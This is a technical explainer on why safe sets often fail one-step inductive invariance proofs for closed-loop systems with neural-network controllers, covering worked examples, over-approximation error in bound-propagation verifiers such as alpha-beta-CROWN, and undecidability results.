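# Why safe sets fail one-step invariance proofs when the controller is a neural network

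## What it means to prove a set invariant in one step

Safety verification of a control system means proving mathematically that the system never enters a state its designers consider dangerous, such as a car leaving its lane or a drone tilting past the angle at which it falls. Testing cannot establish this, because the system has infinitely many possible starting states and can run indefinitely. The usual proof is by induction. One finds a set of states that contains no dangerous state and shows that a single step from any state in the set ends in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it.

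Engineers now train neural networks as controllers, and a verifier (a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function) has to do the one-step check. The check often fails on sets that the real system never leaves.

### The closed loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state x is a vector of numbers such as position, speed and heading. The controller π reads the state and returns an action u = π(x), such as a steering angle. Here π is a feed-forward neural network made of layers of linear maps, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, max(0, z).

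The network runs on a digital computer, so it acts at intervals. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, set out the standard model. The controller reads the state once per period and holds its action constant until the next reading, an arrangement called zero-order hold. The plant's equations then fix the next state, f(x, u). Substituting the controller for u gives the closed-loop map

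F(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which takes the current state to the next one. Designers typically train the network on this discretised model anyway, since millions of trial runs could damage a physical plant and a half-trained controller could wreck it.

The safe set S contains the states that the specification allows, and the initial set X0 contains the states in which the system may start. The problem is to determine whether every trajectory x, F(x), F(F(x)), … that starts in X0 stays in S.

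F gives the plant's state only at the reading times, and the plant keeps moving in between. Song and colleagues account for this motion by bounding how far the plant can drift within one sampling period. They enlarge the proven set by that bound and require that the enlarged set still contain no forbidden states. For most macroscopic plants the drift shrinks towards zero as the period gets shorter, so the hard part of the proof concerns F.

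### Why a finite run proves nothing about later times

The obvious approach is reachability analysis, which applies F to X0 repeatedly and checks whether each image stays inside S. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with a network in the loop. Nobody can compute the exact image in general, so the tool computes a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain it, uses that set as the input to the next step, and repeats. The output is a tube of sets that contains all possible trajectories for the number of steps computed.

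A small example shows the limit of checking a fixed number of steps. Take a plant with one state variable and next state 1.2x + u. Let S = [−1, 1] and X0 = [−0.5, 0.5], and suppose that training has produced a network that computes u = −0.19x, which two ReLU units can represent. Then F(x) = 1.01x. After 50 steps the reachable set is about [−0.82, 0.82], which is inside S, so a 50-step analysis succeeds. At step 70 the largest reachable state passes 1. The growth is easy to notice in this one-dimensional example, but it would be hard to spot by eye in ten dimensions with a real network.

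Longer runs do not solve this, and they take a lot of computation. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) points out that approximation error accumulates over the horizon, so long horizons demand very precise bounds at every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the same growth, where enclosing each image in a box at every step can leave a very coarse final set. Bounded model checking, which hardware verification uses to examine all executions up to a fixed length, has a similar limitation. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is good at finding bugs but cannot prove a design correct when nobody knows how many steps are enough.

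A finite run can still contribute to a permanent guarantee. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, observe that a safety guarantee extends to infinite time once the system is certain to enter a set that it cannot leave. A finite run does not prove that the system cannot leave the set, so that requires a separate proof.

### The induction rule

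Suppose that someone proposes a set I of states. If

1. X0 ⊆ I (the system starts in I),
2. F(I) ⊆ I (one step from anywhere in I ends in I),
3. I ⊆ S (I contains only safe states),

then every trajectory from X0 stays in S forever.

The proof is by induction. The state at time 0 lies in I by condition 1. If the state at time t lies in I, then so does the state at time t + 1, by condition 2. So every state on the trajectory lies in I, and therefore in S by condition 3.

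A set that satisfies condition 2 is an inductive set. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the same three conditions as logical implications and call the second the hardest to check. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces the idea behind these conditions to Robert Floyd's 1967 method for proving programs correct, which Lamport generalised in 1977 to programs with several processes.

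If training had produced u = −0.5x for the small plant instead, then F(x) = 0.7x, and one step would map S = [−1, 1] to [−0.7, 0.7]. This interval lies inside S, so any state that starts in S stays there at every later step. The weaker controller maps S to [−1.01, 1.01] in one step, which extends outside S, so the check fails, revealing the defect that 50 steps of reachability analysis missed.

The natural first candidate for I is S itself, since the specification already supplies it. Condition 3 then holds trivially, and condition 1 requires only that the system start in a safe state. The main thing left to prove is that F(S) ⊆ S.

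This check has to cover the whole of S, because a sampled system can jump from deep inside the set to a point outside it within one period. In continuous time, checking the boundary would be enough, because a continuous trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the set. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) use this fact in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* to get an exact answer for linear plants with ReLU controllers by checking finitely many boundary points.

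### Two meanings of "invariant"

The literature uses one word for two properties, and much of the confusion about failed proofs comes from mixing them up.

In the first sense, an invariant is a set that contains every state reachable from X0. Lamport uses the word this way, for a formula that is true in all states of all possible executions, and adds in a footnote that the term has other meanings.

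In the second sense, no trajectory that starts inside the set ever leaves it, even if the system could never reach that starting point. This is the same property as F(I) ⊆ I. Control theorists call such a set positively invariant or forward invariant, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys these sets and their uses. Lamport calls a formula with this property an inductive invariant, and explains that it differs from the first sense because a step from any state that satisfies the formula must preserve it, even if no execution can reach that state.

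An inductive set that contains X0 is always an invariant in the first sense, by the proof above, but an invariant in that sense need not be inductive. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a very small example. Two integers start at x = 1 and y = 1, and each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x. Since x starts positive and only grows, y never falls, and y ≥ 1 holds at every reachable state. But the condition y ≥ 1 doesn't constrain x. The state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and the next state has y = 0, so a one-step proof of y ≥ 1 fails even though the claim is true of the system.

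Below, "invariant" has the first meaning and "inductive" the second. A million simulated trajectories that stay in S are evidence that S is invariant, but the one-step check tests whether S is inductive.

### What a verifier can check

Even when S is inductive, proving it requires computing F(S), which is rarely possible exactly when F contains a neural network. Zhou and Tripakis encoded the network and the plant as one logical formula and gave it to a solver, which timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats exact reachable sets of nonlinear systems with neural controllers as intractable and computes enclosures instead, as is common practice.

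Such an enclosure is an over-approximation, F̂(S): a computed set guaranteed to contain F(S), and usually larger. The verifier then checks

F̂(S) ⊆ S,

and a set that passes is certified inductive. A pass is conclusive, because F(S) ⊆ F̂(S) ⊆ S. It does not matter how crude F̂ was.

Suppose S is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The verifier bounds each coordinate of F(x) from below and above over the whole box and checks whether those bounds lie within the limits. Song and colleagues do this with the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN, treating plant and controller together as a single function. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, so safe sets with curved edges need an extra step. For sets defined by a limit on some function of the state, Li and colleagues take a box around the set and verify that, for every x in the box, either x lies outside the set or F(x)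 lies inside it.

The tool can return "falsified", "verified" or "unknown", and Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The tool first searches for a violation by taking a large batch of candidate states, moving each along the gradient that worsens the violation, and projecting it back into the box. If any state breaks the condition, the tool returns "falsified". Otherwise it computes bounds and returns "verified" if they are tight enough. If they are too loose, it cuts the box into smaller cells and bounds each one separately until every cell passes, it finds a violation, or time runs out. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

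Song and colleagues found certified sets for all 45 of their test systems, with the controller fixed in advance. Rather than start from a given safe set, they trained a second, invertible network to change the coordinates until a box in the new coordinates passed the check. They changed coordinates because they considered a highly nonlinear system unlikely to have a box-shaped inductive set in its original ones. A baseline adapted from a method for a related problem, in which the controller may change during the search, found no certified sets.

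### What a failure leaves open

When F̂(S) ⊆ S fails, all one knows is that the computed set sticks out of S. Whether F(S) does is a separate question.

The check is exact, however, when S is a box and F̂(S) is the smallest box that contains F(S), because if F(S) fits inside S, so does the smallest box around it. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove the continuous-time counterpart, in which their test is sufficient with any valid bounds and also necessary with the tightest ones. So for boxes, the check is wrong only when the bounds are loose. In practice, bounds on networks are nearly always somewhat loose.

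Four things can make the check fail:

- The property is not inductive: some safe state that the system never visits steps out of S under F itself, as in Bradley's example.
- F̂ is too large: the verifier replaces each ReLU by simpler linear bounds, and the accumulated slack spills over the edge of S.
- The margin, meaning the distance between F(S) and the outside of S, is too small to absorb even a slight excess in F̂.
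- The controller really leaves: somewhere near the boundary the network picks a bad action and pushes the state out.

### Real and spurious counterexamples

A failed check often produces a counterexample to induction (CTI), which is a state in S whose next state lies outside S. Some papers use the term more loosely. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022), for example, allows the violation to lie several steps ahead. With a neural network in the loop, it also matters whether the counterexample is real, meaning F itself makes the step out of S, or spurious, meaning only F̂ allows it.

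Zhou and Tripakis give a toy example of a spurious proof failure. A counter s starts at 0. The plant adds one to s when the controller's action a is negative and resets s to 0 otherwise. The controller outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 when s is 3, so the counter cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is inductive. If the analysis keeps only the range of the controller's outputs, "a is −1 or 1", and discards which output belongs to which state, it must allow the pair s = 3, a = −1. That pair leads to s = 4, which is outside the set, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds if the analysis keeps each state paired with its action.

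Checking whether a counterexample is real or spurious takes little compute. It requires running the network once on the reported state x to get π(x), applying the plant's equations, and checking whether F(x) lies in S. For the counter, F(3) = 0 is in the set, so the counterexample is spurious. For the weak controller of the linear plant, F(1) = 1.01 is outside the set, so the counterexample x = 1 is real. If F(x) is within rounding error of the boundary, floating-point arithmetic is not precise enough, and the check needs exact or interval arithmetic.

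The test checks only one state. If a counterexample is spurious, the bounds were too loose at that state, and a real counterexample may still exist elsewhere in S. A verifier may also return "unknown" without giving a state to test. The best option is then to search for a counterexample, as α,β-CROWN does with gradient steps, but failing to find one does not prove that S is invariant.

A real counterexample disproves F(S) ⊆ S, so tighter bounds cannot make the proof succeed. It need not be a safety bug. Su and colleagues point out that if S is an invariant, every real counterexample to induction is unreachable from X0, since otherwise the system could reach it and leave S on the next step. Bradley's state x = −1, y = 1 is unreachable and therefore harmless. In the linear plant, however, the system does leave S, because the trajectory from 0.5 reaches about 0.993 at step 69 and exits at step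 70. If the specification lets the system start anywhere in S, so that X0 = S, every real counterexample is a violation, because the system can start there and leave S in one step.

Over-approximation can also prove that a failure is real without evaluating any individual state. Zhou and Tripakis cut the candidate set into cells and bound the next states from each cell. If the whole bound for some cell lies outside the set, then every state in that cell leaves the set, however loose the bound is, so the set is not inductive. If the bound lies only partly outside, the cell remains undecided and their algorithm cuts it again.

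## Safe sets that are not inductive even under exact analysis

Even a verifier that computed F(S) exactly would reject many sets that the system never leaves, because it also checks states the system cannot reach from X0.

### A position limit and inertia

Consider a cart on a straight track that must not pass position 1. Its state consists of its position x and its velocity v. The controller chooses the acceleration u, and each step lasts 0.1 time units:

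x⁺ = x + 0.1v
v⁺ = v + 0.1u

Here x⁺ and v⁺ are the position and velocity after the step. The safe set S contains every state with x ≤ 1. In the state x = 1, v = 0.5, the cart is inside S, but its next position is 1.05, which is outside. The action u does not appear in the equation for x⁺, so nothing the controller does in that step can prevent the violation. Braking changes v⁺, but it affects the position only one step later.

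The cart can still be safe. Suppose the controller computes u = −x − 2v, which acts like a spring pulling the cart towards 0 with some friction, and the cart starts at rest somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The cart then moves towards 0 without overshooting, and its speed stays below 0.2. It never comes near x = 1, but S is not inductive because the state (1, 0.5) is a real counterexample to induction.

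*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a set as control invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set. An inductive set meets a stronger condition, because the action the controller actually picks must keep the next state in the set. The set x ≤ 1 is not control invariant, so retraining the controller cannot make it inductive. A one-step proof has to use a smaller set.

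The size of the invariant subset depends on how hard the cart can brake. Suppose that u can be at most 3 in size. A cart at speed 0.5 moves 0.05 in the next step, slows to 0.2 at best, moves another 0.02, and can then stop, so it needs 0.07 of free track. The state x = 0.95, v = 0.5 has only 0.05, so it must be excluded as well. Its next state, at x = 1, is still in S and the violation comes one step later, so removing only the states that leave S in one step would not exclude it.

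The maximal controlled invariant set is the largest part of S from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits forever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) computes it on a grid. For each box of states, the method bounds the next state by a box whose edges vary linearly with the action. This divides the actions into finitely many regions, and all actions in a region put the next state in the same grid cells.

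The cart also shows that the shape of a candidate set matters. In any box a ≤ x ≤ b, c ≤ v ≤ d, the corner (b, d) moves beyond b if d is positive, and the corner (a, c) moves below a if c is negative. So no box that allows motion is inductive, for any controller. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) makes the same observation in continuous time, and explains that the problem is inherent to many mechanical systems because a force affects position only through two integrations.

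A slanted set gets round this. Describe the cart by x and y = x + v instead of x and v. Under the controller above,

x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1y
y⁺ = 0.9y

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then so do x⁺ and y⁺. The set |x| ≤ 1, |x + v| ≤ 1 is therefore inductive. It is a parallelogram in the plane of position and velocity, and at x = 1 it contains only states in which the cart is at rest or moving back. It contains all the starting states and lies inside S, so the cart stays safe forever. The controller never commands more than 3 units of acceleration in this set.

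### A rotating example

For the cart, S is not inductive because of the plant's inertia. In the next example, the cause is the controller's behaviour in the corners of S rather than the plant.

A point moves in the plane, and the controller chooses its displacement, so x⁺ = x + u with x = (x₁, x₂). Suppose that training has produced a controller for which the closed loop is

F(x) = 0.9·R·x,

where R rotates the plane by 45 degrees. In each step the point makes an eighth of a turn around the origin and loses a tenth of its distance from it. Written out, with 0.636 standing for 0.9/√2,

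F(x₁, x₂) = 0.636·(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂).

The controller has to output u = F(x) − x, which is linear in x. A ReLU network can compute a linear function exactly, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). One hidden layer of four neurons is enough for the two outputs.

Let S = [−1, 1]² and X0 = [−0.7, 0.7]². The corners of X0 are its farthest points from the origin, at distance 0.7·√2 ≈ 0.99. Every step reduces the distance to the origin, so trajectories from X0 stay in the disc of radius 0.99, which lies inside S, and the system is safe.

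The one-step check fails anyway, because one step takes the corner (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, to (0, 1.27), outside S. Since F is linear, F(S) is exactly a square with its corners on the axes at distance 1.27 from the origin, so no verifier can find a tighter bound.

The states that step out of S fill four triangles at the corners of the square, about 9% of its area. These states are all at least 1.11 from the origin, and no trajectory from X0 gets beyond 0.99. Every counterexample to induction is therefore real but unreachable from X0. A trajectory starting at (1, 1) would leave S, come back, leave again slightly (to distance 1.03), and then stay inside.

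S is control invariant here, since the action u = 0 leaves the point where it is. A different controller, such as one that gives F(x) = 0.9x, would make S inductive, so retraining is an option, unlike in the cart example. Retraining only to make S inductive would be odd, though, because the present controller already keeps the system safe.

Zhou and Tripakis found the same kind of failure with trained networks. They trained nine controllers of different sizes to steer a point across a rectangular region, and tested whether one candidate box, slightly smaller than the safe region, was inductive for each. Their algorithm proved that the box is inductive for eight controllers and not inductive for the ninth, which has two layers of 128 neurons. That controller may still be safe, because its starting area is small.

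### Which shapes can be inductive

No box larger than a single point is inductive in the rotating example, so shrinking the box does not help. If a box has widths w₁ and w₂, each coordinate of its image has a spread of 0.636(w₁ + w₂), wherever the box is centred. For the image to fit inside the box, this spread must be at most w₁ and at most w₂. Adding the two requirements gives 1.27(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₁ + w₂, which is impossible unless both widths are zero.

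Tilting or slanting the box, which worked for the cart, does not help either. Harapanahalli and colleagues extend their box verifier to parallelograms and their higher-dimensional counterparts by changing coordinates linearly and adding the change to the network as an extra linear layer. In the new coordinates the parallelogram is a box and F has a different matrix M, but the sum of the diagonal entries (1.27) and the determinant (0.81) stay the same. If a parallelogram is inductive for a linear map, then so is a copy of it centred at the origin, so it is enough to consider M on the square [−1, 1]². M maps that square into itself only if the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. With a diagonal sum of 1.27, the determinant can then be at most about 0.54, which is less than 0.81, so no parallelogram is inductive for this system.

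Unlike S, any disc around the origin is inductive, because F maps it to a disc with 0.9 times the radius. The disc of radius 0.99 also contains X0 and lies in S, so it proves safety. An octagon made by trimming the corners of S works too, and is constructed in the section on strengthening. S can also be kept unchanged by using 2-induction, which considers two consecutive steps instead of one.

Boxes also work if the proof may use enough of them. On a grid with cells of side 0.07, the union of X0 and all the cells that lie entirely inside the unit disc is inductive. Each cell's diagonal is less than 0.1, so these cells cover the disc of radius 0.9. One step takes any state in the unit disc into that smaller disc, and therefore back into the union. This proof needs between 500 and 650 cells where one disc would be enough, even though the system has only two dimensions.

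The number of edges an inductive polygon needs depends on how fast the system rotates relative to how fast it contracts. In *Linear Invariants for Linear Systems*, Tiwari (2021) studies spirals in continuous time, dx/dt = −x − ay and dy/dt = ax − y, where a sets the speed of rotation. Four edges are enough at a = 1. At a = √3 there is an inductive hexagon but no inductive parallelogram, and the number of edges needed keeps growing with a. Purely circular motion has no inductive polygon.

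The same limitation appears in discrete time for rotations by an angle that never brings the state back to where it started. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) considers such a rotation, with no contraction, starting from a point at distance 1 from the origin. The visited points fill the unit circle densely. The only inductive set that contains the starting point and is made of finitely many polygons is the whole plane, which cannot prove safety. Yet the unit circle is inductive, and one quadratic equation describes it.

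A failed search may therefore mean only that the family of shapes is too limited. *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for random systems, where a barrier certificate is a function of the state that must not increase on average and that bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The example system has seven states, starts at 0.2, and reaches the unsafe state 10 with probability 0.01. From 0.2 the average next state is 0.4, so a linear function must have a zero or negative slope to avoid increasing on average. But a certificate must also be larger at 10 than at 0.2, which requires a positive slope. No linear certificate exists, although the system is safe with probability 0.99.

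One way to enrich the family is to let a second neural network define the set. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) does this for digital hardware designs. The invariant consists of the states at which a trained network's output stays below a threshold. The method uses a solver to search for violations, adds them to the training data, and repeats. If no setting of the weights fits the data, it enlarges the network and retries, up to a preset limit. On pure safety problems it only matched the best existing tools, and its large speed-ups came on problems that also require the system to make progress. A richer shape also makes each check harder, and for a continuous plant with a neural controller, the solver would have to handle two networks in the same formula.

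### An inductive invariant always exists

If a system is safe, some inductive set proves it. The set of all states reachable from X0 meets the three conditions of the induction rule: it contains X0, one step from a reachable state gives another reachable state, and the whole set lies in S because the system is safe. *Set-Based Invariants over Polynomial Systems* (Casagrande, Cimatti and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the smallest invariant. The largest inductive set inside S contains all the states from which the system never leaves S. Any inductive proof of safety uses a set between these two.

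In the rotating example, one step turns the square X0 into a smaller square rotated 45 degrees, and a second step produces an upright square of half-width 0.567, which fits inside X0. Later steps add no new states, so the reachable set is the union of the first two squares, an eight-pointed star. This set is inductive but not convex, so a verifier that works with a single convex set could not use it.

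The cart is harder to analyze, although it is also linear. Its starting states form a line segment in the plane of position and velocity. After t steps they form another segment through the origin, with slope −t/(9 + t). The slope differs at every step, so the reachable set consists of infinitely many segments, and no finite number of steps reaches them all. Casagrande and colleagues show that their basic algorithm, which accumulates reachable states and tests whether the result is inductive, runs forever on a safe system of this kind if it computes everything exactly. They add that it converges on a larger class of systems when it over-approximates. The parallelogram for the cart illustrates why, since four inequalities describe a set that contains all the segments, along with many states the cart never visits.

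Some reachable sets are more complex than infinite unions of simple pieces. In *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* (2001), Blass and Gurevich point out that for programs consisting of one loop, an invariant always exists as a set, and a sufficiently powerful logical language can always express one by a formula. They then construct a loop with three whole-number variables that start at 0, and it uses only addition of one, doubling and halving. The loop never ends, but any inductive invariant that proves this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every state whether it belongs to the set. This is because an inductive invariant has to contain every state the loop reaches and exclude every state from which it would stop, and no algorithm can separate these two groups of states in their loop.

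### Finding one is undecidable

Zhou and Tripakis mention in passing that discovering inductive invariants automatically is generally undecidable. The proof for neural controllers comes from Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024). It starts from two-counter machines, which are simple computers that follow a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction can raise or lower one of two counters, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

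Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its outputs are the same quantities after the instruction. The plant copies the network's output into the state, so running the control loop runs the machine. If the bad states are those at the line "stop", the loop is safe exactly when the machine never stops. An algorithm that decided safety for all such loops would therefore solve the halting problem. Six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state are enough for the construction. The counters can grow without limit, which a physical state cannot do, but Schilling and Zimmermann also cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag that gives undecidability for networks with activations cut off at 1.

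A system is safe exactly when S contains an inductive invariant, so whether one exists is also undecidable. Undecidability also implies that some safe ReLU loops have no inductive invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe loop of this kind had one, a program could decide safety by alternating between simulating one more step from the starting state and testing one more candidate from a list of all such sets. Each test is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so solvers for linear arithmetic can settle it. For an unsafe loop, the simulation would eventually find the violation, and for a safe loop, the program would eventually reach a candidate that proves safety.

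The search for an inductive invariant remains undecidable even when the program is known to be safe. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proved this for programs with linear arithmetic and invariants that use one convex polyhedron per program location. His construction turns a counter machine into a program that never reaches its bad state, whether or not the machine stops, but the existence of a polyhedral proof of safety depends on the machine.

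The program records the step number t together with the sum t(t + 1)/2, so the points it visits lie on a parabola. If the machine stops, there are finitely many points and a bounded polyhedron can enclose them safely. If it runs forever, the polyhedron must be unbounded and therefore contains a straight ray. The parabola eventually rises above any such ray, so the polyhedron contains states below the parabola, from which the program's steps lead to the bad state. Six numerical variables are enough for this construction. Monniaux concludes that general methods for finding such invariants must be incomplete or limited to special classes of polyhedra.

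The problem becomes decidable once the shape of the set is fixed. For boxes, or for polyhedra whose face directions are chosen in advance, only the positions of the faces are unknown. Monniaux explains that the conditions on these positions form a decidable problem in linear arithmetic, but that the general decision procedures do not scale. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the problem is also decidable for unions of polyhedra when the system is a single linear map that has to avoid one given point. A system can be safe even if no set of the chosen shape proves it, as with boxes in the rotating example.

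## How one-step over-approximation makes a true invariant fail the check

The square in the rotating example fails the one-step check because F itself moves its corners outside the square. A set S that F maps into itself can also fail if the over-approximation F̂(S) extends outside S.

The excess can come from the network's ReLUs, the step that combines the state with the action, the equations of a nonlinear plant, or the shape of the set that the verifier returns.

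### A failure with room to spare

Take a plant with one state variable, x⁺ = x + u, and a controller that computes u = −0.5x. Two ReLUs are enough for this controller:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

The closed loop F(x) = 0.5x maps S = [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], so S is inductive.

The simplest verifier computes an interval for each quantity in turn. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. The first adds between −0.5 and 0 to the action u and the second adds between 0 and 0.5, so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The plant adds x and u, so the verifier adds their intervals and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The check fails because this interval extends beyond [−1, 1].

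The value 1.5 requires x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time. But the controller outputs 0.5 only at x = −1, and at x = 1 it outputs −0.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

A better analysis of the network alone would not help, because [−0.5, 0.5] is exactly the range of actions that the controller takes on S. All of the error comes from the addition, which combines the two ranges as if any state in S could occur with any action in [−0.5, 0.5]. The controller fails the check even though it pushes the state towards 0, while a controller that always outputs 0 would pass, since x⁺ = x stays in [−1, 1].

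### Linear bounds and relaxed ReLUs

The verifier can keep the connection between state and action by bounding every quantity with linear functions of x instead of fixed numbers. This is exact for the linear parts of the network, but the verifier has to replace each ReLU with straight lines.

Let z be the input of one neuron, and suppose that z lies between L and U for every state in the box. If L ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if U ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are already linear. If L < 0 < U, the verifier uses

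αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

with any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (L, 0) and (U, U). Together with the two extreme lower lines, 0 and z, it forms a triangle around the graph. The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is −UL/(U − L). This gap is 0.5 for a neuron whose input ranges over [−1, 1] and only about 0.09 for [−0.1, 1], so a neuron that is almost always on adds little error.

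The verifier α,β-CROWN applies these lines backwards, as Li and colleagues describe. It starts from the expression to be bounded and replaces each ReLU by one of its lines until only x remains. For an upper bound, a ReLU with a positive coefficient takes its upper line, and a ReLU with a negative coefficient takes its lower line. In the example, the expression is

x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

so ReLU(x) becomes αx and ReLU(−x) becomes 0.5(1 − x). With α = 0.5 the upper bound is 0.5x + 0.25, and the same steps give the lower bound 0.5x − 0.25. Over [−1, 1], these bounds give F̂(S) = [−0.75, 0.75], and S passes.

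The upper bound peaks at 1 − 0.5α, so α = 0 gives exactly [−1, 1], which passes with no margin, and α = 1 gives the true image [−0.5, 0.5]. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool can adjust to tighten the final bound.

In a deeper network the verifier must also compute L and U for the later layers, and loose limits in one layer widen the triangles in the next. The method that takes the least computation is to push intervals through each layer. If the inputs of a layer have centres γ and radii r, its outputs have centres Wγ + b and radii |W|r, where W is the weight matrix and b the constant terms. Because of the absolute values, the radii can't cancel. Suppose two neurons always equal each other and range over [0, 2], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the formula gives [−2, 2].

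Li and colleagues rerun the backward procedure for each of these neurons, which they consider the tightest option. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a combination that needs less computation, with intervals for the networks and linear bounds from α,β-CROWN for the plant. The method computes both separately on each small cell of the state space, where the ranges are narrow.

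### Joining the controller's bounds to the plant

Harapanahalli and colleagues warn that naive bounding easily loses a controller's stabilising effect. They bound the network above and below by linear functions with the same slope:

Cx + d₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + d₂

They then add the plant's sensitivity to the state to C times its sensitivity to the action, and multiply the sum by the range of x. In the scalar example, both sensitivities are 1 and C = −0.5, so the range of x is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Bounding the state and the action separately multiplies the range of x by 1 and then adds the range of the action.

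One test of the method, in continuous time, used two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and an ordinary linear controller makes the follower track it. Certifying a first invariant set, an eight-dimensional parallelogram, took 0.38 seconds. In that set the leader's position and velocity are within 0.06 of their resting values, while the obstacles that the network learned to avoid are more than 3 units away. The result proves that the vehicles stay near the resting point, but not that they get there safely.

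If the plant moves between controller readings, the verifier also has to integrate the plant's equations over each period. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval. The method writes the controller's linear bounds in the same variables as the state, so the integration preserves the dependence between them.

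### A nonlinear plant

A linear plant adds no further error to linear bounds, but most plants are nonlinear. For example, a car's position changes in proportion to its speed times the cosine of its heading, so the verifier needs linear bounds for the cosine and then for the product.

For products, α,β-CROWN uses McCormick's bounds. If p lies in [p₁, p₂] and q lies in [q₁, q₂], then pq is at least

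q₁p + p₁q − p₁q₁ and q₂p + p₂q − p₂q₂

and two similar planes bound it from above. Even the better of the two lower planes can be too low by a quarter of the product of the two widths, with the worst error at the centre of the box. Suppose the speed ranges over [0, 2] and the cosine over [0, 1]. The error is then up to 0.5, which becomes 0.05 in the car's position if a step lasts 0.1 time units. Halving both ranges divides the error by four.

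In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use these bounds in a related check to try to prove that the states where a network's output is at least 0 form a control invariant set. The condition they check multiplies the network's gradient by the plant's equations. They bound the plant with first-order Taylor expansions and the products with McCormick's planes, which gives a linear condition that implies the original one. Where the linear condition fails, they split the cells into smaller ones and recheck. This let them verify larger networks than earlier methods that gave the nonlinear condition to a general-purpose solver.

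A plant model can also contain a neural network, as in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, where a learned term corrects a standard model of the plant. The verifier then has more nonlinear functions to relax.

### The shape of the computed set

Even if the verifier bounds each coordinate of the next state perfectly, its output is still a box. This doesn't affect the result of the check if S is also a box, as the first section explained, but it can make the check fail if S has another shape.

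The unit disc is inductive for the rotating system, which maps it to a disc of radius 0.9. The smallest box around the image is [−0.9, 0.9]², whose corners are 1.27 from the origin, outside the unit disc. A verifier that checks whether this box lies inside the disc therefore rejects an inductive set, even though its bounds on each coordinate are exact.

To avoid this, the verifier can bound the function that defines the set. For the disc, it checks that the squared distance of the next state from the origin is at most 1 for every state in the disc. This removes the error from the box, but the verifier now has to relax the squares, which adds some error unless it cuts the disc into small cells.

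In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) studied which shape of enclosing set to use for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Their method replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints and solves an optimisation problem for the smallest enclosing set of a given kind. For a polytope, the user chooses the direction of every face in advance, and the optimiser finds how far out each face must lie. They report that well-chosen directions can give very tight sets, but that finding good directions in high dimensions can be prohibitively hard. They suggest using ellipsoids in high dimensions because they scale better.

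### The bridge between controller and plant

At the 2024 NASA Formal Methods Symposium, Zhou and Tripakis presented a method that recovers the link between state and action without linear bounds on the whole loop. At the time, neural network verifiers could not handle the plant's equations, and the general-purpose solver Z3 could but was too slow on networks.

Their method divides the work between the two tools. Let I be the candidate set. A bridge is a statement about the state and the action such that

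1. if x is in I and u = π(x), then the bridge holds for x and u,
2. if the bridge holds for x and u, then f(x, u) is in I.

Together, these conditions imply that one step from I ends in I. The neural network verifier handles the first and Z3 handles the second.

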